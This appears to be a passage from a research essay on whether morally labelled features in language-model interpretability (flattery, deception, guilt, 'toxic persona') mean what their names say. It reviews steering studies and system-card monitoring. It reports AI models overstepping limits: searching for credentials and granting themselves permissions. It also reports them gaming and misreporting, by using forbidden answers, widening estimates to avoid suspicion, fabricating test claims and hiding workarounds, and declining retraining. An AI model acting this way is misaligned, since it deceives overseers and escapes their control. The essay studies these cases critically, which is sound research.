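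$$\text{normal contribution} \approx f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}) \qquad\quad \text{effect of clamping} \approx \big(c-f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g})$$

The steering effect and the feature's normal contribution both contain the factor $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}$, which measures how strongly the direction pushes towards flattery. Steering gives information about this factor, but the normal contribution also depends on the feature's activation, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which clamping overwrites. If the feature is inactive when Claude flatters someone unprompted, it contributes nothing to that flattery, even if steering has a large effect. If it is active at a tenth of its maximum, clamping it to five times its maximum has about 49 times the effect of its normal activity. The approximation also becomes inaccurate for large changes, so researchers can't simply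 scale the steering result down to normal activation levels.

A second problem is that a language model continues the text it is given. Steering with a feature that represents "this is a scene in which someone flatters another person" makes flattery more likely to come next, including when Claude is the next speaker. A feature for portrayals of flattery would therefore pass the steering test as easily as one that tracks Claude's own flattery.

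Switching a feature off gives better evidence of what it ordinarily does. Templeton and colleagues gave a model a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects, although it was the 70th most active across the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

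On two such prompts, the basketball question and a sentence about a sad character, Templeton and colleagues found that the strength of a feature's activity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of removing it. The approximation of the feature's normal contribution had a correlation of about 0.81, so researchers can use it to estimate which features contribute to an ordinary answer. Templeton and colleagues do not report these results for flattery or the forgotten word.

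### Deception features and truthful answers

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered Llama 3.3 70B with features whose labels mention deception or role-play. They told the model to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked it to answer honestly whether it was conscious at that moment. Whether or not the model could be conscious, the experiment matters here because the features had a large effect on its answers.

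In each trial, Berg and colleagues picked two to four of the features at random and lowered or raised them together. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials when the features were lowered, and in 16% when they were raised. Steering single features had similar effects. The model never claimed experience after any of the three control prompts, which involved Roman history, ideas about consciousness or no preparation, whether the features were lowered or raised.

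Berg and colleagues also applied the steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Another model judged 44% of the answers truthful when the features were lowered and 20% when they were raised. Lowering the features gave the better score in 28 of 29 categories. Berg and colleagues conclude that the features may track honesty in general. They write that the results, taken at face value, imply that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences.

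One of the features has the label "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues steered a feature with the same label in the same model, and neither extreme stopped the model from lying in their hidden-role game. The two are probably the same feature, although matching labels can't prove it. If so, lowering it is associated with more truthful answers to trivia questions but doesn't prevent the model from lying about its role in the game.

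That counts against reading the label as a general inclination to deceive. The instruction to win the game may have outweighed the feature's effect. But the results of Berg and colleagues also have other explanations.

Raising the features may make the model more likely to talk about deception and artificiality. When they were raised, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as "a fabrication". Another of the steered features concerns instructions to conceal an artificial nature. Raising it could make talk of machines and illusions more likely, and in answers about consciousness such talk usually accompanies a denial of being conscious.

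Lowering the features may also weaken the model's usual assistant character, so that it continues in the style of the prompt. With the features lowered, its answers were short and meditative, such as "Yes. I am here. Now." The control prompts didn't establish that style, which would explain why lowering the features had no effect there.

The TruthfulQA result could also have little to do with deception. The judging model had to call each answer either truthful or deceptive, so honest mistakes counted as deception. Steering that made the model careless would lower the score as much as steering that made it dishonest. Berg and colleagues give no score for the unsteered model, so it isn't clear whether lowering the features improved its answers, raising them worsened its answers, or both. They also report no comparison with unrelated features steered equally strongly.

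Berg and colleagues checked whether the features merely undo safety training by trying prompts on violence, self-harm and other sensitive subjects, and saw little systematic change. However, the average toxicity rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was higher with the features raised (2.05) than with them lowered (1.00). This is weak evidence, with 20 trials per subject, but it suggests that raising the features does more than reduce honesty.

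Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by asking the model questions with known answers. After the same meditative prompt, they could lower the features' activations and ask the model whether it is a language model and whether it is a human being.

| Possible effect of lowering the features | "Are you a language model?" | "Are you a human being?" |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers more honestly | Yes | No |
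| The model agrees with whatever the question suggests | Yes | Yes |
| The model avoids the subject of being artificial | No, or an evasive answer | Yes, or an evasive answer |

The question about consciousness can't do this job, because nobody can mark the answers.

### When raising and lowering a feature have the same result

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, describes an odder steering result. A user asked an early version to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it said so, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested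 reading that memory.

Anthropic then steered the feature in both directions and generated new continuations. Lowering it reduced the search for credentials, as one might expect if the feature had been driving the search. The model didn't consider looking in the running program and worked on the task by ordinary means. But raising the feature also reduced the search, and the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that make a model incoherent.

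The feature seems closer to a recognition that some code is risky than to an inclination towards unsafe acts or an aversion to them. Raising an inclination should produce more unsafe acts, as should lowering an aversion, and neither fits these results. Later parts of the model can use the recognition in different ways. The risky option has to come up before the model can take it, but marking it clearly as risky can also trigger a refusal.

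The two effects could combine, because the share of runs in which the model acts is the share in which the option comes up, multiplied by the share of those runs in which the model doesn't refuse.

| Feature | Option comes up | Model refuses when it does | Model takes the unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Unchanged | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Raised slightly | 80% | 10% | 72% |
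| Raised strongly | 100% | 90% | 10% |

In some other settings, Anthropic found that moderate steering made misconduct more common, while stronger steering made it less common by leading to refusals. In the credentials case, a rise would be harder to see if the option already came up in nearly every run, because raising the feature could then add little except refusals.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation, which it calls a "dual role". It proposes that such features represent a forbidden action along with a negative connotation, which at high strength engages a circuit for guilt and refusal. As evidence, it compared the feature with its vectors for emotion words, and the ten closest were all for negative, high-arousal emotions. This fits a negative connotation, but the cosine similarities were at most 0.13. The three closest words were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", none of which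 is guilt, so the proposed guilt circuit remains a guess. The published figure for this experiment also covers only one transcript.

The finding suggests another reading of the results from Llama. If the "tactical deception" feature also has a negative connotation, strengthening it might make the model give its most cautious replies, and in a conversation about consciousness the cautious reply is the standard denial. The model would then deny having experiences more often without being more dishonest.

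The same investigation shows that a label's moral tone can be a poor guide to the effect of steering. Anthropic took real sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, cut them off just before that point and let the model continue. Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. These vectors come from stories about emotions, not from an SAE, but the same lesson applies to SAE features.

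Anthropic also measured how active the emotion vectors were without steering. Vectors for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless steps in otherwise similar sessions, and vectors for negative emotions were less active. This matches the steering results, which makes it more plausible that these vectors influence ordinary behaviour. No such comparison exists for the "sycophantic praise" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

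Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. So even a label supported by careful steering in one version of a model needs to be tested again in the next.

### The "toxic persona" feature

The best evidence for a morally loaded label combines steering with a change in the model's own behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers found that the narrow training made a few features more active in general, and they called the one with the most control over the bad behaviour "toxic persona". Raising it in a normal model produced malicious answers, and lowering it in the badly trained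 models made them less frequent.

This shows much more than the flattery experiment did. The feature became more active when the model's behaviour got worse, and suppressing it improved behaviour that steering had not caused. The answers were also the assistant's own, so the evidence supports a claim about conduct. The word "persona" is well chosen because it describes a manner of speaking but not the reason the model adopts it. The evidence is equally consistent with a model that means harm and with one that has no aim of its own and continues a conversation as a villain would.

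A smaller experiment on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, partly reproduced the result using bad medical advice. The experimenters listed the 200 features that best matched the change in each model's activations and picked ten that seemed relevant to the misconduct. Setting those ten to zero in a single layer greatly reduced the rate of harmful answers and left the text coherent. Some harmful answers remained, so the ten features don't fully explain the misconduct.

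The features in the Llama model also show that harmful conduct can depend on features with harmless labels. One responds to prompts that ask the assistant to play an evil character. Another responds to opposites in general and to prompts that tell the assistant to do the reverse of what it normally does. This feature could plausibly turn good advice into bad advice without representing malice. A third responds to requests for nonsense. The experimenters removed all ten features together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

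Many of the selected features also became more active in a model trained on good medical advice, though less so. Some of the change may therefore come from narrow training in general, so a rise in a "misaligned" feature's activity doesn't by itself show that the training data were bad.

### AxBench and its rebuttal

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests steering on a larger scale. It steers a model towards a concept while the model follows an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem. Another model then rates the text from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads as fluent English ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

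$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C}+\dfrac{1}{I}+\dfrac{1}{F}}$$

A text that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, so a poem that repeats "baseball" until it stops making sense scores 0. SAE features did badly on this test. Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform them, and that just asking the model to include the concept works much better.

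Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the labels and the choice of features were partly to blame. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag each post with its subjects. They treated each feature in two layers of Gemma 2 9B as a possible detector for each tag, predicting that a post has the tag if the feature is active on a large enough share of its tokens. They scored each pairing with a version of the F1 measure:

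$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts that have the tag and activate the feature, $FP$ is the number that activate it without having the tag, and $FN$ is the number that have the tag but don't activate it. A feature therefore scores high only if it is both specific and sensitive. The weight $w$ corrects for how common the tag is. With the value that Jørgensen and Hansen chose, a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative when 1% of posts have the tag.

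After filtering out rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs of tags and features from each forum. They chose a separate steering strength for each pair, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features. On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Prompting still did better overall, but only slightly better on the rating for including the concept.

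The most useful result for the debate about labels is that steering became only slightly worse when Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the filter based on a feature's effect on the output. Without this filter, they chose the labels purely from the texts that activate the features, and raising the features still produced the labelled subjects. This is good evidence that a carefully tested label can describe both what activates a feature and what the feature does.

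The result covers a small, favourable selection of the about 131,000 features in each SAE. The tags name topics, such as "baseball", and a text counts as including baseball if it talks about it. If the tag were "honesty", a poem in praise of honesty would score well, even if the model lied in its next answer. A moral version of the benchmark would need to rate what the model does when it has a chance to deceive or flatter, as well as what it writes about.

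Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research. They value it as a causal check on labels that might otherwise reflect quirks of one set of texts. Their view seems right for topic labels, because a reader can see directly from the output whether the label fits.

### Good label scores and useful steering

Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature can respond reliably to something and still have no effect on the output. The SAEs with the best labels may therefore not be the best for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs of five types on three models. They measured each SAE's interpretability by the detection scores of its labels, and used AxBench to measure how well it steered the model.

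They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way}-\text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation between label quality and steering performance was 0.30, which means that when one SAE had better labels than another, it also steered better in about 65% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which have about 50 active features per token, and close to zero among the least sparse.

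Wang and colleagues suspected that features with little effect on the output were obscuring a closer relationship between interpretability and steering. They selected features by how much raising each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores or better, from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of the gain may come from trying several groups of features for each SAE and keeping the best. But the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero.

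The study compares whole dictionaries, so a well-labelled feature might still steer better than a badly labelled one from the same dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that this can happen when the labels come from large sets of tagged texts. But a high average label score is a poor reason to expect a dictionary's "honesty" feature to change how honestly a model answers. To find out, researchers have to steer that feature in situations where the model would otherwise lie.

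## How developers use morally labelled features in reports on their models

AI developers publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a new model. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" to find misconduct during training and to describe the model's internal state when it misbehaved. Even a quite inaccurate label can help find misconduct, because somebody reads the transcript afterwards. Descriptions of the model's internal state depend much more on the label being accurate.

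### Monitoring training with labelled features

The monitoring covered transcripts from post-training, which are records of the model working on its training tasks. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and listed concepts to look for in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts, which the researchers used to find features for each concept. They also added features they had noticed in individual transcripts. Contrastive selection can pick up surface cues even when the list of concepts is fixed in advance.

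For each sampled transcript, the pipeline recorded a feature's highest activation and flagged the transcript if this value reached the 99th percentile of a comparison sample. Claude then clustered the flagged transcripts and removed clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading a text about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. Claude searched the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour, and people reviewed the worst.

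This filter separates the model's own misconduct from text that only discusses or portrays misconduct. It is needed because the features can't make this distinction. The evidence that a flagged transcript shows real misconduct comes from reading what the model did. Anthropic doesn't report how many clusters the filter removed, although readers could learn a lot about the labels from that number. If nine out of ten transcripts flagged for "strategic manipulation" were spy stories, the label would describe a subject that sometimes coincides with misconduct.

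The threshold also flags transcripts whether or not anything is wrong. On text similar to the comparison sample, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts by construction. If *n* features vary independently, the share that at least one of them flags is

$$1-0.99^{\,n}$$

With 20 features this comes to 18%. Real features overlap, so the true share would be lower, but most flags could still be false alarms. Long transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because they have more chances for a high value. A flag is therefore a reason to read a transcript, but only weak evidence of what it contains.

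The method seems to have worked as a way of choosing what to read. It brought up an episode in which the model searched for files on how its work would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model couldn't complete a task with the tools it was given and found a way around the limits. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, but never used feature activity directly as a training signal. Avoiding that was sensible, because Cundy and Gleave found that training with a weak lie detector can produce models that lie without being caught.

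But a useful alert doesn't show that the label is accurate. The feature active during the search for grading criteria was labelled "strategic manipulation", although the model wasn't manipulating anybody at that point. Anthropic describes a clearer case in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. A classifier meant to detect boredom flagged a transcript in which the model copied from a reference solution and didn't mention this in its final report. The alert was valuable, although the classifier wasn't meant to detect cheating.

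Anthropic gives examples of what the monitoring found in Mythos Preview but doesn't estimate what it missed. The researchers could mix the flagged transcripts with an equal number of randomly chosen ones and ask reviewers to read them all without knowing which were flagged. If the reviewers found much more misconduct in the flagged transcripts, that would show that the features are useful for monitoring, regardless of how they are labelled.

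### Guilt over a missing tool

Two episodes in the Mythos Preview card led Anthropic to quite different conclusions about the model's attitude to what it was doing.

| | The emptied files | The blocked setting |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The model had to delete some files but had no tool for it, because of a bug in the training task. It emptied them instead. | A safety check stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a program. The model agreed with the block, then planned a way around it. |
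| Labels of active features | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing | Policy violation, evasion and secrecy |
| Other evidence from the activations | None reported | Decoded text that described the workaround as legitimate |
| Anthropic's conclusion | The model represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong | The model registered that it was circumventing a check, but not that this was wrong |

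Anthropic produced the decoded text with an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the model trained to turn an activation vector into a short description. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, but considers repeated mentions of a concept, especially at several tokens, solid evidence that the activations represent that concept.

The conclusion about the blocked setting is the more careful of the two, because Anthropic consulted a second source before deciding what the model thought of its own action. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active while the model wrote out its plan, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model was doing. For the model's attitude, it used the verbalizer's decoded text, which included the judgement that leaving the setting to the user was "the right call". This evidence isn't decisive,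 since the verbalizer may only have restated a justification that the model was composing.

There is much less evidence for the conclusion about guilt. The task involved deleting the files, so emptying them came close to what the user wanted, and Anthropic accepts that the result was a valid solution. The only restriction was the missing tool. The model would have had to treat this as a prohibition to regard the workaround as morally wrong, and the feature is the only evidence Anthropic cites that it did. The feature might also respond to makeshift solutions, apologies for not doing something properly, or the loss of a file's contents.

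Some of the difference between the two conclusions comes from the labels. Unlike "secrecy", which refers only to a way of acting, "guilt" refers to an attitude to an action. If someone had labelled the first feature "apologies for botched work" and one of the others "furtive wrongdoing", the conclusions might well have been reversed, even with the same activations.

Rerunning this episode with different instructions could test the guilt label. The user would say in advance that emptying the files is fine if deletion fails in one version, and forbid it in another. A feature that tracks wrongdoing should be much more active in the second. If its activity stayed the same, it would be responding to something else about the situation.

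Anthropic mentions the guilt feature because of a reasonable worry that rewarding a model for an action it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions. The company says only that this could happen "in principle". Fixing the faulty task makes sense even if the label is mistaken. A mistaken label would matter more if readers took the episode as evidence that Claude has a conscience.

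### Concealment and excuses

In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview also covered up what they had done. One model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While investigating another problem, it ran too broad a search, and the results included the answer. It used the answer without disclosing that it had done so. It also widened its estimate's margin of error to avoid arousing suspicion, and wrote that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic did not see such cover-ups in the final version.

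Features labelled as avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active while the model chose the margin. The labels fit here, but readers hardly need them, because the model's written reasoning already shows why it chose that margin. Researchers could use the episode to test the features by finding cases where a model widens a margin for an honest reason, such as noisy data, and checking that the same features stay inactive.

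Anthropic also drew two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, which the researchers took as a sign that the exposure was accidental. When the model later reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, features for rationalizing theft and for "just following orders" were active. The researchers took this as a sign that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But if the exposure was accidental, the explanation was at least partly true.

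The second observation has a simpler explanation. A person who says "I didn't mean to see it" is making an excuse whether or not the claim is true, and a feature for excuses could be active in both cases. The model was also about to misuse the answer, which is another reason features for theft might be active. The inactive features in the first observation are weak evidence of innocence because features miss many cases.

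In another cover-up, the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and arranged for the change to undo itself. It wrote in a code comment that this was for tidiness. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Internal evidence could be most useful in cases like this, because a reader might have accepted the stated reason. But malicious programs often remove their own traces, so a feature for such programs could respond to the form of the code regardless of why the model wrote it.

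Anthropic marks some claims about motive as speculation. When the model searched for credentials it had not been given, features for persisting after failure and for changing approach were active alongside features for risk. Anthropic speculates that the model's "desire to accomplish the user's goals" outweighed its assessment of the risk. The active features are consistent with this explanation, but also with a model that had learned to try the next method whenever one fails, without weighing the risk against the user's goals.

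The researchers had trouble explaining misconduct more generally. Cheating on tasks and overstepping instructions became more common during post-training, but they could not trace the change to particular internal representations. In some cases an ordinary text search of the training data worked better. They searched for key phrases or commands from the behaviour and found examples that had directly reinforced it. This evidence doesn't address guilt or manipulation, but it comes closer than an active feature does to explaining why the model acted as it did.

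### From labels to decoded sentences

By June 2026, SAE features had a smaller role in this monitoring. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic trained probes for concerns such as dishonesty and reward hacking, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. A Claude-based investigator then examined the worrying transcripts, mainly with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The NLA's activation verbalizer gives the investigator a sentence instead of a fixed label.

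The researchers also tried to use SAE features to measure grader awareness, in which the model represents that something will grade its work, but they failed. They suspect that either the SAEs had no such features or the procedure for interpreting features was inadequate. They think both problems probably arise because the concept is complex and has several parts. Deception is at least as complex, since it involves a speaker, a listener, a fact and an aim.

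Decoded sentences can express such combinations, but as with feature labels, it can be unclear whether they reflect the topic of a conversation or the model's motives. In one simulated conversation, an investigator discussed autonomy with the model and asked whether it would consent to certain retraining. The model calmly declined and said that it would not sabotage anything. The decoded text at the same tokens included "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution". Anthropic cautions that the decoder may have produced these associations because the conversation was about autonomy and retraining, even if the model had not adopted them. A feature labelled "sabotage" would call for the same caution, though a full sentence is easier to read as a thought than a label is.

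To test what grader awareness does, the researchers derived steering directions by comparing a plain statement that the assistant is writing code with versions that mention grading or exploiting a judge. Steering against grader awareness made the model less likely to advertise its good conduct, announce that it was following instructions, or flag minor decisions as judgement calls. It also lowered the rewards the model received for its behaviour in those training tasks. The effects were mostly on style, but they support a causal claim, which the decoded sentences alone cannot do. They also show a risk in labelling features, because a feature that was active when a model described itself as careful and honest might reflect a habit that pleases graders.

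The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 addresses motives more directly. Anthropic grouped the investigator's findings into patterns and had each one rated on a five-point scale for how informative the decoded state was about the model's motivations. One pattern, "awareness of wrongdoing", covers actions that the model represents as "wrong or against the rules" but describes as routine. This definition combines being wrong with being against the rules, which Anthropic had distinguished in the episode of the blocked setting. In that episode, the model seemed to represent a rule without representing it as wrong to get around it.

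"Fabrication awareness" is a better-supported name. In one example, the model claimed to have tested two strategies for a computer game, although it had no way to run code in that conversation. The decoded text included the words "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript alone shows that the claim was false, and the decoded text adds evidence that it was not just a slip. Anyone can check the decoded text against the transcript because it refers to one specific fact.

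The same card has an example relevant to labels such as "empathy" and "care". Over many simulated months, the model talked with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It declined to make major decisions for the user and kept pointing them towards a therapist and the people in their life. Anthropic considers this good conduct, but the decoded text described one reply as "scoring-maximizing". Taken literally, the phrase would mean that the model was kind in order to score well. It could also accurately describe the setting, since the conversation was a test. A model might recognize a test and still give the same advice, for the same reasons, as it would to a real user.

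For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a judge model to score the investigator's findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the decoded state connects to a concrete choice or action. For evaluation awareness, the model has to treat the situation as a test, and this has to shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of the audit transcripts reached that score for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

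That definition includes a claim about cause, but the judge only reads what the investigator found. If the decoded text mentions a test just before the model refuses a harmful request, suspicion of a test could explain the refusal, but a model that would have refused anyway could leave the same record. Anthropic had acknowledged that it could not determine whether such a suspicion contributed to a similar refusal by Mythos 5. In the post, cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. The same objection would apply to a score for "awareness of wrongdoing".

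### What is left of the qualifications

People outside Anthropic can't test these features on their own texts, so they depend on how the company words its findings and on whether the qualifications stay attached to the labels. The review announced in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was but did not test the model.

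Some caveats appear in the technical part of a model card but not in its summary. In the technical part of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic writes that decoded text on its own shows the model associating its situation with certain concepts, but doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about them or acting on them. In the summary, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless actions and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Most readers will see only the summary, and many will take "aware" in its everyday sense, in which a person who is aware of breaking a rule can be blamed for it.

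The wording changes in the same way between a paragraph and the caption below it. Mythos 5 once abandoned an exhaustive search after a single attempt, although it had 2.43 million tokens left. The decoded text mentioned an exhausted budget. Anthropic writes in the paragraph that a "mistaken internal association" may partly explain the early stop, but in the caption it describes this as something the model "believed".

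Outside summaries can simplify further. *White-Box Interpretability*, a web page about the methods in the Mythos Preview card, presents those methods as a way to understand "why it behaves the way it does". Its list of learned features includes "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", next to labels for security bypasses and risky code. A reader who sees only that list cannot tell that the guilt feature was active because, or at least while, the model was dealing with a missing tool.

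The reader's notes *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* preserve more of the uncertainty. Their writer attributes interpretations to the company, with phrases such as "Anthropic seems to think", and warns that the selection contains a higher proportion of concerning items than the card does. Both practices take only a few words. For the emptied files, it would be just as short and more accurate to report that a feature Anthropic associates with guilt was active while the model worked around a missing tool.

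## What would justify a moral name, and what would justify a motive

A developer who reports that "a feature associated with guilt" was active is being careful, but readers may ask what would justify dropping "associated with". Philosophers, psychologists and interpretability researchers have proposed standards for naming things that nobody can observe directly. Most of them were writing about subjects such as airplanes, anxiety or grammar, so their standards need some adapting to fit a word like "honesty".

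### Activity and function

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, starts from the fact that people who have learned a concept can tell what it applies to and can use it, as a child who has learned addition can solve new sums. Part of a network therefore represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

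Many supposed concept detectors do badly on the second test. In one image network, researchers linked up to 37 units to the concept "airplane". But removing units linked to a class of images lowered accuracy on that class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units don't represent the concept. The drop may also be small because other units compensate, in which case the test is too strict for any single unit.

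Requiring both tests would be clearly better than labelling a feature from its top-activating examples. But a feature for portrayals of honesty could pass both, because removing it would make the model worse at predicting what an honest character says next.

A feature can even pass both tests when the model makes no use of what it tracks. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample of this kind from earlier research, and a simplified version shows how it works. Suppose the direction $\mathbf{u}$ tracks whether a speaker is honest, but no later part of the model uses it. A perpendicular direction $\mathbf{v}$ strongly affects whether the model admits mistakes, but ordinary activations never vary along it. Both have length 1, and a feature points halfway between them:

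$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Leaving out everything else, the activation vector is $\mathbf{u}$ on honest passages and zero on dishonest ones. If the feature's activation is $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}$, it is 0.71 on honest passages and 0 on dishonest ones, so the feature tracks honesty perfectly. Switching it off on an honest passage leaves

$$\mathbf{u}-(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}=\frac{\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}}{2}$$

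The component along $\mathbf{v}$ was 0 and is now −0.5, so the model becomes less likely to admit mistakes. The edit changes the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Researchers could detect this by replacing the whole activation vector with the one from a matched dishonest passage. In this example, that wouldn't change how likely the model is to admit mistakes, because neither vector has a component along $\mathbf{v}$.

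### Construct validity

Freiesleben's tests assume that researchers already know which cases are instances of the concept, which is easy for airplanes but hard for honesty. Psychologists had the same difficulty with qualities such as anxiety and hostility, which have no accepted measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described how to validate a test without one. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the quality its users say it measures. No single result can show this, so researchers derive many predictions from their theory of the quality and check whether the evidence as a whole fits them.

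In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs no interpretation if the test only has to predict sweating. A claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety is harder to justify, because the test could instead measure academic ambition. The two interpretations predict different reactions to other threats, such as losing money. If the scores are also unrelated to social class and career aims, ambition becomes a less likely explanation.

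The same reasoning applies to an "honesty" feature, which might instead track bad news, solemnity or apologies. If it does, it should be active on some passages where a feature for honesty would not be, such as a weather warning or an insincere apology. A low correlation between the feature's activity and solemnity would be as informative as a high correlation with honesty.

Cronbach and Meehl also warn that researchers can't keep a label by explaining away every negative result: "Rationalization is not construct validation." This is tempting with SAE features, because researchers can blame absorption whenever a feature is inactive on an honest statement. They may be right, but they should have to find the narrower feature that activated instead and show that it carries the missing information. Otherwise no inactive case could count against the label.

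People also have to agree on what the word means. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test works and the other that it fails. For honesty, developers would have to decide how to treat white lies, omissions and role-play. The problem is common in AI research. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, for example that of "harmlessness". The review recommends defining a quality precisely and measuring its components separately.

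By 1955, many studies had measured empathy by how well a judge could predict another person's answers to a questionnaire after a short meeting. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge saw people in general, so they weren't evidence of an ability to read a particular person. Similarly, if an "empathy" feature were equally active before every warm reply, whatever the user had said, its activity wouldn't be evidence of an ability to read a particular user.

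### Agreement where it should exist, and only there

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. Different methods of measuring the same quality should agree (convergent validation), and measures of different qualities should not agree too closely (discriminant validation). Checking both requires at least two qualities and two methods. One of their examples uses data from 1934, when schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test.

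| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Honesty (classmates' ratings) and honesty (word test) | 0.12 |
| Poise (classmates' ratings) and honesty (word test) | 0.16 |
| Honesty and courtesy (both classmates' ratings) | 0.74 |
| Honesty and school drive (both classmates' ratings) | 0.78 |

The two measures of honesty hardly agreed, and the word test for honesty matched the ratings of poise slightly better than the ratings of honesty. The classmates' ratings of honesty would have looked good judged only by their reliability, which was 0.80, but they correlated almost as strongly with courtesy and school drive. The children may have been recording little more than whom they approved of.

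Researchers could compare a feature's activation with a behavioural test, such as whether the model's report matches what it does next. An "honesty" feature should agree more closely with the behavioural test of honesty than with a test of politeness or a "politeness" feature from the same dictionary. The features that researchers selected for sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B would have done poorly on this comparison, because they tracked flattery but not agreement with the user's beliefs.

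Researchers can use the vocabulary of construct validity without testing whether their measures are valid. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

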